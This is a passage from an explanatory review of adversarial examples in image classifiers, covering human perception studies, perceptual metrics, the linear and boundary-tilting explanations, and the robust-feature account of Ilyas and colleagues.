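Harding and colleagues later tested FGSM digits on 300 people, and JSMA digits on another 300, with no time limit. In one task, people named a single digit. In another, they saw two images and said whether both showed the same digit, which is a question about the label and not about whether the images were identical. Their accuracy was:

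| Task | Images | JSMA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Unaltered | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Name the digit | Altered | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Same digit or different? | Altered digit and its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Same digit or different? | Altered digit and a digit of the class the network chose | 99.7% | 94.8% |

FGSM lowered people's accuracy at naming the digit by about 15 percentage points, so "without difficulty" is too strong for these images. But they were altered more than those of Goodfellow and colleagues. Harding and colleagues chose the most heavily altered digits available and reported the total change instead of ε. That total ranged from 78.4 to 313.6, with a mean of 296.1. Dividing it by 784 pixels implies an ε between 0.1 and 0.4, and close to 0.4 for most images. People would presumably do better at an ε of 0.25.

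The targeted network had misclassified all of these altered digits, while people still read more than four in five correctly. The changes were plain to see, but most people still gave the digits their original labels. When people saw the original beside the altered digit, they recognised the two as the same digit 95.0% of the time, so the comparison removed much of the difficulty.

### Why a norm is only a proxy for perception

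The L-infinity norm does not account for what surrounds a pixel, so a perturbation with the same ε is easier to see on smooth areas than on textured ones. In a clear sky, two neighbouring pixels might differ by one level. If FGSM with an ε of 8 levels raises one and lowers the other, they differ by 15 or 17 levels, and the sky looks grainy. In a lawn, neighbouring pixels may already differ by 40 levels. The same step changes that difference to 24 or 56, and the lawn still looks like grass. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give texture painted into a plain background such as the sky as their example of a highly salient change.

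Brightness and colour also affect how visible a change is. Elsayed and colleagues note that a small change can look larger in the dark parts of an image. Liu and colleagues note that the norm treats red, green and blue alike, although the eye is not equally sensitive to them. A standard formula for converting colour to grey gives green a weight of 0.587 and blue 0.114. Raising a pixel's green value by 10 levels therefore makes the pixel about 5.9 levels brighter, while raising its blue value by 10 adds only 1.1, even though both changes have the same L-infinity norm.

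The 2026 study of image-and-text models compared how noticeable four attacks were at the same ε. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all with ε = 16. The researchers told them that half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 were altered, so the result ranks the attacks but doesn't give a detection rate. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. The sample is small, but the gap is large for attacks with the same limit on every pixel.

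Placement can make an even bigger difference when the attacker changes only a small patch. *IAP* (2025) describes a method that places a patch where it will be hard to see and shapes it to blend in. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered and clean images. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs when the patch came from this method, and in 94.5% when it came from another method.

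A change can also have a large norm and still be hard to see. Shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (black to white) one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The fourth value changes by the full range, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, the highest possible. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel has this effect at every sharp edge, yet hardly anyone would notice. An attack with ε = 8/255 could never make this change, although people would notice it less than graininess across a clear sky.

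### Measures meant to match human vision

Researchers often supplement the norm with measures from image processing. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes. Higher values mean a closer match. On the 0 to 1 scale, an unclipped FGSM step has an MSE of ε² if no slope is zero, so

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

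For FGSM, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on ε. At ε = 0.04, it is 28.0 decibels whether the picture shows a sky or a lawn. Like the norm, PSNR does not account for a pixel's surroundings.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when an altered image is closer to the original, can be a misleading measure of how visible a change is to people. Liu and colleagues made two altered versions of one photograph, one with FGSM at ε = 0.04 and one with an attack that shifts and bends parts of the picture. The FGSM version was closer to the original by PSNR, at 28.35 against 27.36, but observers found its changes more visible. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means least visible, they gave the FGSM version 0.33 and the bent version 0.58. The researchers' labels for these changes were "annoying" for FGSM and "slightly annoying" for the bending.

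*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists several alternatives. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for the closest match. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal features that a deep network computes from two images. According to the survey, LPIPS agrees with human vision better than traditional measures. But adversarial perturbations disrupt deep networks, so in principle the LPIPS distance could be large between two pictures that look the same to a person. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) also uses network features but compares whole collections of images, and Liu and colleagues consider it too imprecise to judge a single picture.

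In their tests, PSNR was the best existing measure overall despite its faults, but its correlation with the observers' scores was below 0.89. They then trained a model on those scores to predict visibility, and its predictions had a linear correlation of 0.984 with the scores. That is a large improvement, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the researchers' own photographs and attacks. An attacker who optimised an image against the model might find changes that it predicts to be invisible but that people can see.

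### Matching the noise to the picture

Some attacks try to make a perturbation less noticeable by controlling its spatial frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a method that divides these patterns into 15 frequency bands and limits the perturbation at each frequency using a table of just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect.

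Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda based the limits on the perturbation on the image itself in their method, input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP), published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) explains that IFAP first computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, as other attacks do. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the perturbation and reshapes it to follow the image's spectrum, which records how strongly each frequency is present. A picture of coarse gravel would therefore receive mostly coarse noise, while a picture of woven fabric would receive finer noise.

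Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. The university reports that the altered images resembled the originals in structure and texture more closely than images from existing attacks did, and still fooled a wide range of networks. The perturbations also survived JPEG compression and blurring better than those of existing attacks, because a filter that removes the noise also removes part of the picture.

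The evidence that IFAP looks more natural to people is weaker. Doshisha University describes only tests with computed measures and mentions no human viewers. One measure, Freq_Cossim, which the researchers invented, scores how well the noise's spectrum matches the image's. IFAP enforces this match by design, so a high score shows that the method works as intended, not that people notice the noise less. An image's overall spectrum also doesn't show where its detail lies. Unless the method treats regions separately, a picture that is half lawn and half sky could still get grass-like noise in the sky. Researchers could test whether people find IFAP images harder to tell from the originals side by side, and whether people are less likely to suspect tampering when they see an IFAP image alone.

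### Fooling people who see an image briefly

Even a visible change might mislead people who have little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They computed targeted perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. They set ε to 32 levels, which is large enough for people to notice.

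Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt visual processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each image carried a perturbation towards the wrong answer, such as "dog" for a cat image.

Any noise of this strength might cause mistakes, so some images carried the same perturbation turned upside down. It was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. Veerabadran and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and estimate the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat-and-dog sessions, only 22 of the 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one.

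Some trials had no correct answer. Participants might see an image of an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" at ε = 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, they chose the targeted class more than half the time. Noise that only hid the aeroplane would favour neither answer, so poor image quality can't explain this result.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that the perturbations generally didn't change the label for people with unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by asking 50 people online to classify cats and dogs at their own pace. Participants usually chose the correct label, with an error rate of 13.5% for the upright perturbation and 8.9% for the inverted one. The researchers concede that at 32 levels the perturbation may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

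### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone asked people to predict the machine's label, without flashing the images briefly. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most people also did better than chance when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, or when all 48 labels were on the screen.

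These patterns are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since nobody altered a picture that had a correct label. Another experiment used digits that JSMA had altered until a network misclassified them. Two hundred people tried to guess the network's answer, which was always a different digit from the one they saw. Of these people, 89% did better than chance, and for 73% of the digits, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. These percentages show how widespread the ability was but not how often people guessed correctly, since a person who was right only slightly more often than chance still counts towards the 89%.

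*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much it means when people and networks agree about adversarial images. The agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between images, and the paper attributes much of it to educated guesses from superficial features. For example, someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob might pick "bagel" because of the colour. Five experiments varied the images, the available answers, the attack and the network's training data. Once these factors were controlled for, agreement fell to nearly chance.

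Participants had to set aside what they saw and guess at an error, so even strong agreement would not mean that the digits had fooled them. Their guesses suggest that people can interpret something in the perturbation, at least with JSMA, whose changes to a digit can be large and easy to see.

### What a bias above chance shows

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and tested much smaller changes, with ε at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, which might show an omelette. One version was perturbed towards a wrong class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck". In some blocks of trials people said which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

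Asking both questions about the same pair rules out the explanation that people simply preferred a version because it looked sharper or more distorted, since they would then have had no reason to switch to the other version when the question changed. Their choices did follow the question, and the bias towards the targeted class averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance across the four values of ε. The bias was smaller when ε was 2 levels, where people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

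An effect of 52% is weak. Suppose the perturbation determines a person's choice on some trials and the person guesses on the rest. It would then determine the choice on 4% of trials, because 4 + 96/2 = 52. By the same calculation, it would determine about 71% of the network's choices. The real process is surely more complicated, and inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%. Still, the effect is reliable only as an average over many people and trials, and nobody could detect it in a single answer.

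*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) shows that information from a change of two levels can reach the visual system and influence a choice, even though participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A viewer's sincere statement that two images look identical therefore doesn't prove that the viewer can't distinguish them.

This result doesn't directly contradict the finding that people performed at chance on face photographs at 4 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two altered images, which can differ by twice ε, and asked a different question. The face study was also small, with 780 judgements at each ε. Random variation of nearly 2 percentage points in either direction is normal with that many judgements, so the study could easily have missed a bias the size of the one that appeared at 2 levels.

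Being fooled means giving the wrong label. The forced choices could not measure that, because neither version of the omelette was a cat and nobody could answer "omelette". When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

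## The linear explanation and its critics

A change of two levels per pixel, which people barely notice, is enough to make a standard ImageNet network mislabel most photographs. Before 2014, the usual explanation was that deep networks are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers, which are easy to fool when they have enough inputs.

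### How small changes add up

The argument starts with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Write $w_i$ for the weight of pixel value i. As in FGSM, an attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the mean size of a weight.

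This perturbation has an L-infinity norm of ε however many pixels the image has, but the shift in the score grows with n. If m stays the same, an attacker can shift the score by any amount in a large enough image, even with changes too small for an image file to store. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should ignore such changes, since a camera that records 8 bits per value discards them.

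The linear explanation's remaining premise is that trained deep networks are close enough to linear around an image for the same arithmetic to apply. All of its conclusions about deep networks depend on this premise.

### Why random noise does so little

Suppose each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the average shift is zero. The typical size of the shift (the standard deviation) is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. If every weight has size m, this is εm√n, so the matched perturbation shifts the score √n times as much. The table shows the shifts for a change of one level (ε = 1/255) when every weight has size 0.01.

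| Image | Pixel values | Matched shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.031 | 0.0011 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 55 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 388 |

Real weights differ in size, which reduces the ratio and so the attacker's advantage over chance. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 80% of √n, which is still roughly 22 for a digit and 310 for the ImageNet photograph.

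This explains why training on noisy images does little to protect a network from FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise, using the same ε of 0.25 as their attack. FGSM caused an error rate of 86.2% in the network trained with noise that shifted every pixel by exactly ε, up or down at random, and 90.4% in the network trained with noise that shifted each pixel by a random amount up to ε. For a network trained without noise, the error rate was 89.4%. Random noise almost never produces the harmful combination of pluses and minuses, so the networks had little chance to learn to resist it.

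The comparison with noise isn't evidence that networks are unusually linear, though, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough step. The linear explanation depends on whether the network is still approximately linear over a step of size ε.

### Signs of linearity in deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately make networks nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers tune S-shaped units to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. If this near-linearity also makes networks easy to fool, then some of the design choices that help with training also make networks more vulnerable.

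The researchers moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores changed in straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets, because a path through such pockets should keep switching between right and wrong labels. The straight segments themselves prove less, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so any straight path through its inputs gives a plot like this. The length of the segments is more informative, but this plot shows it for only one image.

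Radial basis function (RBF) networks offer a contrast. A linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves further in the direction of its weights. An RBF unit has a template μ, and a simple version responds to an image x with

$$e^{-\beta\|x-\mu\|^2}$$

where β is positive. The response fades in every direction away from the template. This would explain why the RBF network, unlike the maxout network, had almost no confidence in its errors on FGSM digits.

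The same difference appeared when the researchers fed in 10,000 images of pure noise and counted any probability above 0.5 for a digit as an error. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, a softmax classifier without hidden layers on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. But besides being less linear than maxout networks, RBF networks generalise poorly. The researchers also tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data. The results support the idea that fading responses prevent confident mistakes, but the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits.

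### Why one image fools several models

The linear explanation also covers transfer attacks. A perturbation can fool a nearly linear network without exactly matching the network's gradient, as long as enough of its changes point the right way and ε is large enough, so many directions are harmful. Classifiers trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one will often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data, in which case they should also make the same mistakes.

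To test this, the researchers computed adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of them, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network makes fewer errors on these digits. Among the digits that each model misclassified along with the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same label as maxout 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

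A model that picked at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, so even the RBF network did far better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that its behaviour has a strong linear component. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier that misreads a 4 is more likely to answer "9" than "0". The difference of 30 percentage points between the two models is therefore better evidence for the linear account than the 84.6% alone. The researchers say that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that transfer.

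*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the broad range of harmful directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers searched for the shortest change that would alter a network's label, then the shortest such change at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance needed grew slowly, and in a normally trained network the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction. Random mixtures of these directions usually met the decision boundary, where the label changes, not much further away. This counts only mixtures that did so within the valid pixel range, in some cases as few as 40%, but the result still fits a broad region of adversarial examples far better than isolated pockets.

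### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the scaling argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the attacker's shift grows with n, but so does the ordinary score, which is also a sum over n pixels. Increasing n therefore doesn't make the shift larger relative to the score.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They trained a linear support vector machine at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers misread 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, was about 0.16 in both cases, so the larger images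 were no easier to attack.

For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that can change the label is

$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|\text{score}|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

if the image has room for every pixel to move that far. The four-pixel classifier described earlier had a score of 1 and weights whose sizes added up to 8, so it withstood any ε below 1/8. Copying every pixel would double both the score and the sum, leaving the limit at 1/8. More pixels help the attacker only if the sum of the weights grows faster than the scores of ordinary images.

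Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that the original argument assumes that the size of the weights doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n. Engineers usually start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n, so that its output stays in the same range. At the start of training, a single linear unit's score on an ordinary image therefore stays about the same size as n grows, while the shift from a perturbation matched to the weights grows like ε√n. Changing every input value by one brightness level (ε = 1/255) shifts the score by about 0.11 for an MNIST digit and 1.5 for an ImageNet photograph. The second shift is 14 times as large as the first, while the original argument would predict 192 times.

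Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √n growth holds at the start of training for many standard architectures. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, but it weakened and finally disappeared as they applied stronger regularisation. This may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no growth, since they regularised their classifiers so heavily that less regularisation would have improved accuracy.

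Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the arithmetic another way in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They kept the image the same size and limited how many pixel values the attacker could change. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they picked pixel values at random and ran PGD on those values only. If k of the n values can change, a linear model predicts a shift of εmk, so an attacker who can change a tenth of the values needs ten times the ε for the same shift. When they plotted the success rate against ε × k/n, the curves for different values of k almost coincided. Under an L2 limit, the model predicts that success depends on ε × √(k/n) instead, and the results matched that too.

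Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't apply to this experiment, because the ordinary score stays the same while k changes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small contributions from many pixels add up in deep networks, but it doesn't show that larger images are more vulnerable.

### Boundary tilting

Some linear classifiers with thousands of inputs have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer for an image from the black class, an attacker has to turn the right half at least grey, and by then a person would also doubt the label.

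They also doubted that Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on 3s and 7s was very relevant to the panda example. The changes to the digits were large and plainly visible. The classifier's weights looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is a sensible pattern for a classifier to use. The changes that fooled GoogLeNet were invisible and looked like fine static.

Their alternative explanation is geometric and treats each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary, and an image is easy to attack if it lies close to that boundary. For comparison, they use the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and labels a new image by the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. If the classes are 3s and 7s,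 the shortest path from the average 3 across the boundary leads directly towards the average 7, so the image visibly changes towards a 7.

Suppose the two average images lie at −1 and +1 along one direction, and ordinary images don't vary at all in a second direction. Tilting the boundary by 85° towards the second direction therefore changes none of their labels, but it reduces the distance from each average image to the boundary from 1 to cos 85°, or about 0.09. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a small step almost entirely along the second direction. Random noise rarely points in that direction when there are thousands to choose from.

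Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by reflecting an average image i in the boundary. If m(i) is its reflection and j is the average image of the other class, the strength is

$$s = \arctan\frac{\|j-m(i)\|}{\|i-m(i)\|}$$

For the nearest-centroid classifier, i reflects onto j and s is zero. As the boundary gets closer to i, s approaches 90°. When the boundary passes midway between the averages, s is the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier.

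The tilt hardly affects accuracy even if ordinary images vary slightly in the second direction. In one calculation, Tanay and Griffin gave the second direction a millionth of the variance of the first, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changed the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

Such weights can arise when two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal. A classifier can then add 5 times the first and subtract 5 times the second while barely changing its score on ordinary pictures. But an attacker who raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01 raises the score by 0.1. The extra weights increase the sum in the denominator of the formula for $\varepsilon_{\min}$ without increasing ordinary scores. Pushing neighbouring pixels in opposite directions also produces fine static, which matches the appearance of the perturbations. Boundary tilting therefore keeps the idea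 that small changes add up, but adds a condition that the 2014 argument lacked.

Tanay and Griffin thought that classifiers tilt because they overfit. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. With regularisation, the boundary deviated by about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted even the noise images, and the deviation rose to 87°. The classifier was still linear, but barely perceptible static could now fool it. On MNIST, weakening the regularisation raised the deviation from 4° to 83°, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

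They suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same fault, but they tested only linear classifiers. One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with overfitting as the explanation. When they rescaled each pixel before training and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the error rate on new digits fell to 1.2%, yet the deviation was about 86°. So a classifier can evidently tilt almost as far as possible and still do well on new images.

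### Straight or steep?

These experiments leave open whether deep networks are close to linear over an FGSM step. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and its slope changes at the boundaries between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes exactly every point where a straight line between two images crosses a boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur reasoned that if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region.

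Instead, the lines crossed many regions. The researchers compared the number of regions per unit length in the FGSM direction with the number in a random direction. For normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the lines showed no excess in the FGSM direction.

Counting regions is a harsh test, since a step could cross hundreds of them while the network's slopes barely changed. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the step and found an average difference of over 250%. They concluded that the slopes at the original image describe the network poorly over the whole step.

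FGSM can still succeed when the slopes change, as long as the total effect of its pixel changes keeps raising the loss. Suppose the slopes at 784 pixels each drift by 2.5 times their original size, in random directions. The drifts mostly cancel, and the typical error in the total is only about 9%. Real drifts may not be random, so this shows only that an attack can succeed despite a 250% difference. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage from attacks. A more direct check would follow the score itself along the FGSM direction. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) defines a measure of this kind, which is close to zero for a network with strong local linearity.

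The success of multi-step attacks, such as Kurakin and colleagues', also counts against a strictly linear explanation. These attacks recompute the gradient at each step, which would gain them little if the gradient never changed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that local non-linearity must be a critical factor, since multi-step attacks outperform single-step ones.

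The strongest evidence against the linear explanation comes from networks trained to resist attacks. These networks are more linear than ordinary ones, but they should be less linear if linearity caused the vulnerability. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in an image crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in these networks. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks, and that the boundaries of normally trained networks curve more sharply in adversarial directions than in random ones. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) also cites experiments in which networks became more robust as the number of linear regions around their data fell.

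Linear functions can differ in steepness. If one score rises by 0.1 for each unit of change in the input and another rises by 10, both are linear, but an attacker needs a hundred times the change to move the first score equally far. Robust networks can be more linear than ordinary ones and still resist attack because they are less steep. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability closely tracks the average size of the input gradient, and that penalising large gradients in training helps even against multi-step attacks.

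*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. But a network can lose accuracy because its slopes are steep, because they stay constant over the step, or both, and only the second makes it linear. This measure depends on the linear explanation being right, so it can't be used to test it.

The 2014 argument's account of the attack has held up well. The slopes at an image usually point to a harmful direction, and tiny changes to many pixels add up along it, while random changes cancel out. The claim that linearity causes the vulnerability has not held up, because a linear classifier can be immune and deep networks become harder to fool as they become more linear. An image is vulnerable when the slopes, added up over all its pixels, are large compared with the classifier's margin for the correct label. Neither the number of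 pixels nor linearity explains why training makes the slopes so large in directions that people hardly notice. Tanay and Griffin attributed this to overfitting, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still have no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

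## Explanations from learned features and high-dimensional geometry

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the patterns an attack exploits occur in ordinary photographs and help a classifier label new ones, although people can't see them. Tanay and Griffin had instead attributed the steep slopes to overfitting, which would make these patterns accidents of the training images and useless for classifying new ones.

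### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. With two classes, the label y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some positive ρ

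$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

where E is the average over images x and their labels. The feature is also robust if it still points to the correct class, on average, after an attacker has shifted it as far as possible in the wrong direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive γ, where Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. A useful feature that doesn't meet this condition even with γ = 0 is non-robust.

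Suppose the classes are cats and trucks, and furriness averages 0.8 in the formula for usefulness. If an attacker with a small ε can reduce that average by only 0.1, it stays positive at 0.7, so furriness is robust. Suppose also that a faint texture averages 0.3. If the same attacker can reduce that by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, and the texture now points to the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Goh split the pictures into component patterns and measured how useful and robust each one was. The finest patterns were low on both measures, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust. But adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a useful, non-robust feature.

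Ilyas and colleagues explain why ordinary training picks up such features by analysing a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of points. Suppose the classes have averages of 1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages of 0.1 and −0.1 in another direction, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the wide direction gets about 84% of points right, while one that uses both gets about 99%. The best weight for each direction is its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the wide direction and 40 for the narrow one. The average point of the positive class then scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and an attacker can bring that to zero with a shift of 0.125 along the narrow direction, compared with the shift of 1 needed against the classifier that ignores that direction.

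The boundary here is tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, but the tilt adds 15 percentage points of accuracy on new data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training in this setting acts as though every direction were noisier than it is. A simplified version of this adds 0.1 to both variances. The weight of the narrow direction then drops from 40 to about 1, the attacker needs a shift of about 0.75, and accuracy falls to about 87%.

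### Training on labels that look wrong

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything a classifier can use on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image until a normally trained network assigned it to that class, and stored it with the target class as its label. A picture of a cat might now be labeled "deer". For CIFAR-10 the perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.5, an average of about 2.3 levels per value, so a person still sees a cat and the label is wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

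They built one such training set with random targets and another with fixed targets, in which every image of a class gets the same wrong label. The new networks' accuracy on the ordinary test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
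| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more informative, even though its accuracy is lower. If all the cats in the training set are labeled "deer", a network could fit the set by learning that cat shapes mean "deer". It would then mislabel the cats in the test set, and likewise every other class. Or it could learn that the faint pattern in the perturbation means "deer", which would help on the test set only if real photographs of deer also contain that pattern. The network reached 43.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, so it learned a good deal from the perturbations even though the visible shapes in the training images were paired with the wrong labels.

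In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. They altered a randomly chosen image until it produced activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer similar to those from a given training photograph. The altered image contained the photograph's features that the network used, and anything left over from the starting image was unrelated to the label. A new network trained normally on these images resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a normally trained network to create the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Since only the training images differed, ordinary training doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable.

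The feature explanation also accounts for transfer attacks, because networks trained on similar photographs would find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

They conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, since ordinary training doesn't make a classifier prefer a tail or ears to an equally predictive texture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight is too coarse or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture.

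### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019, several with new experiments. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) asked whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and then used it to label the training set. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong, unaltered and with the wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

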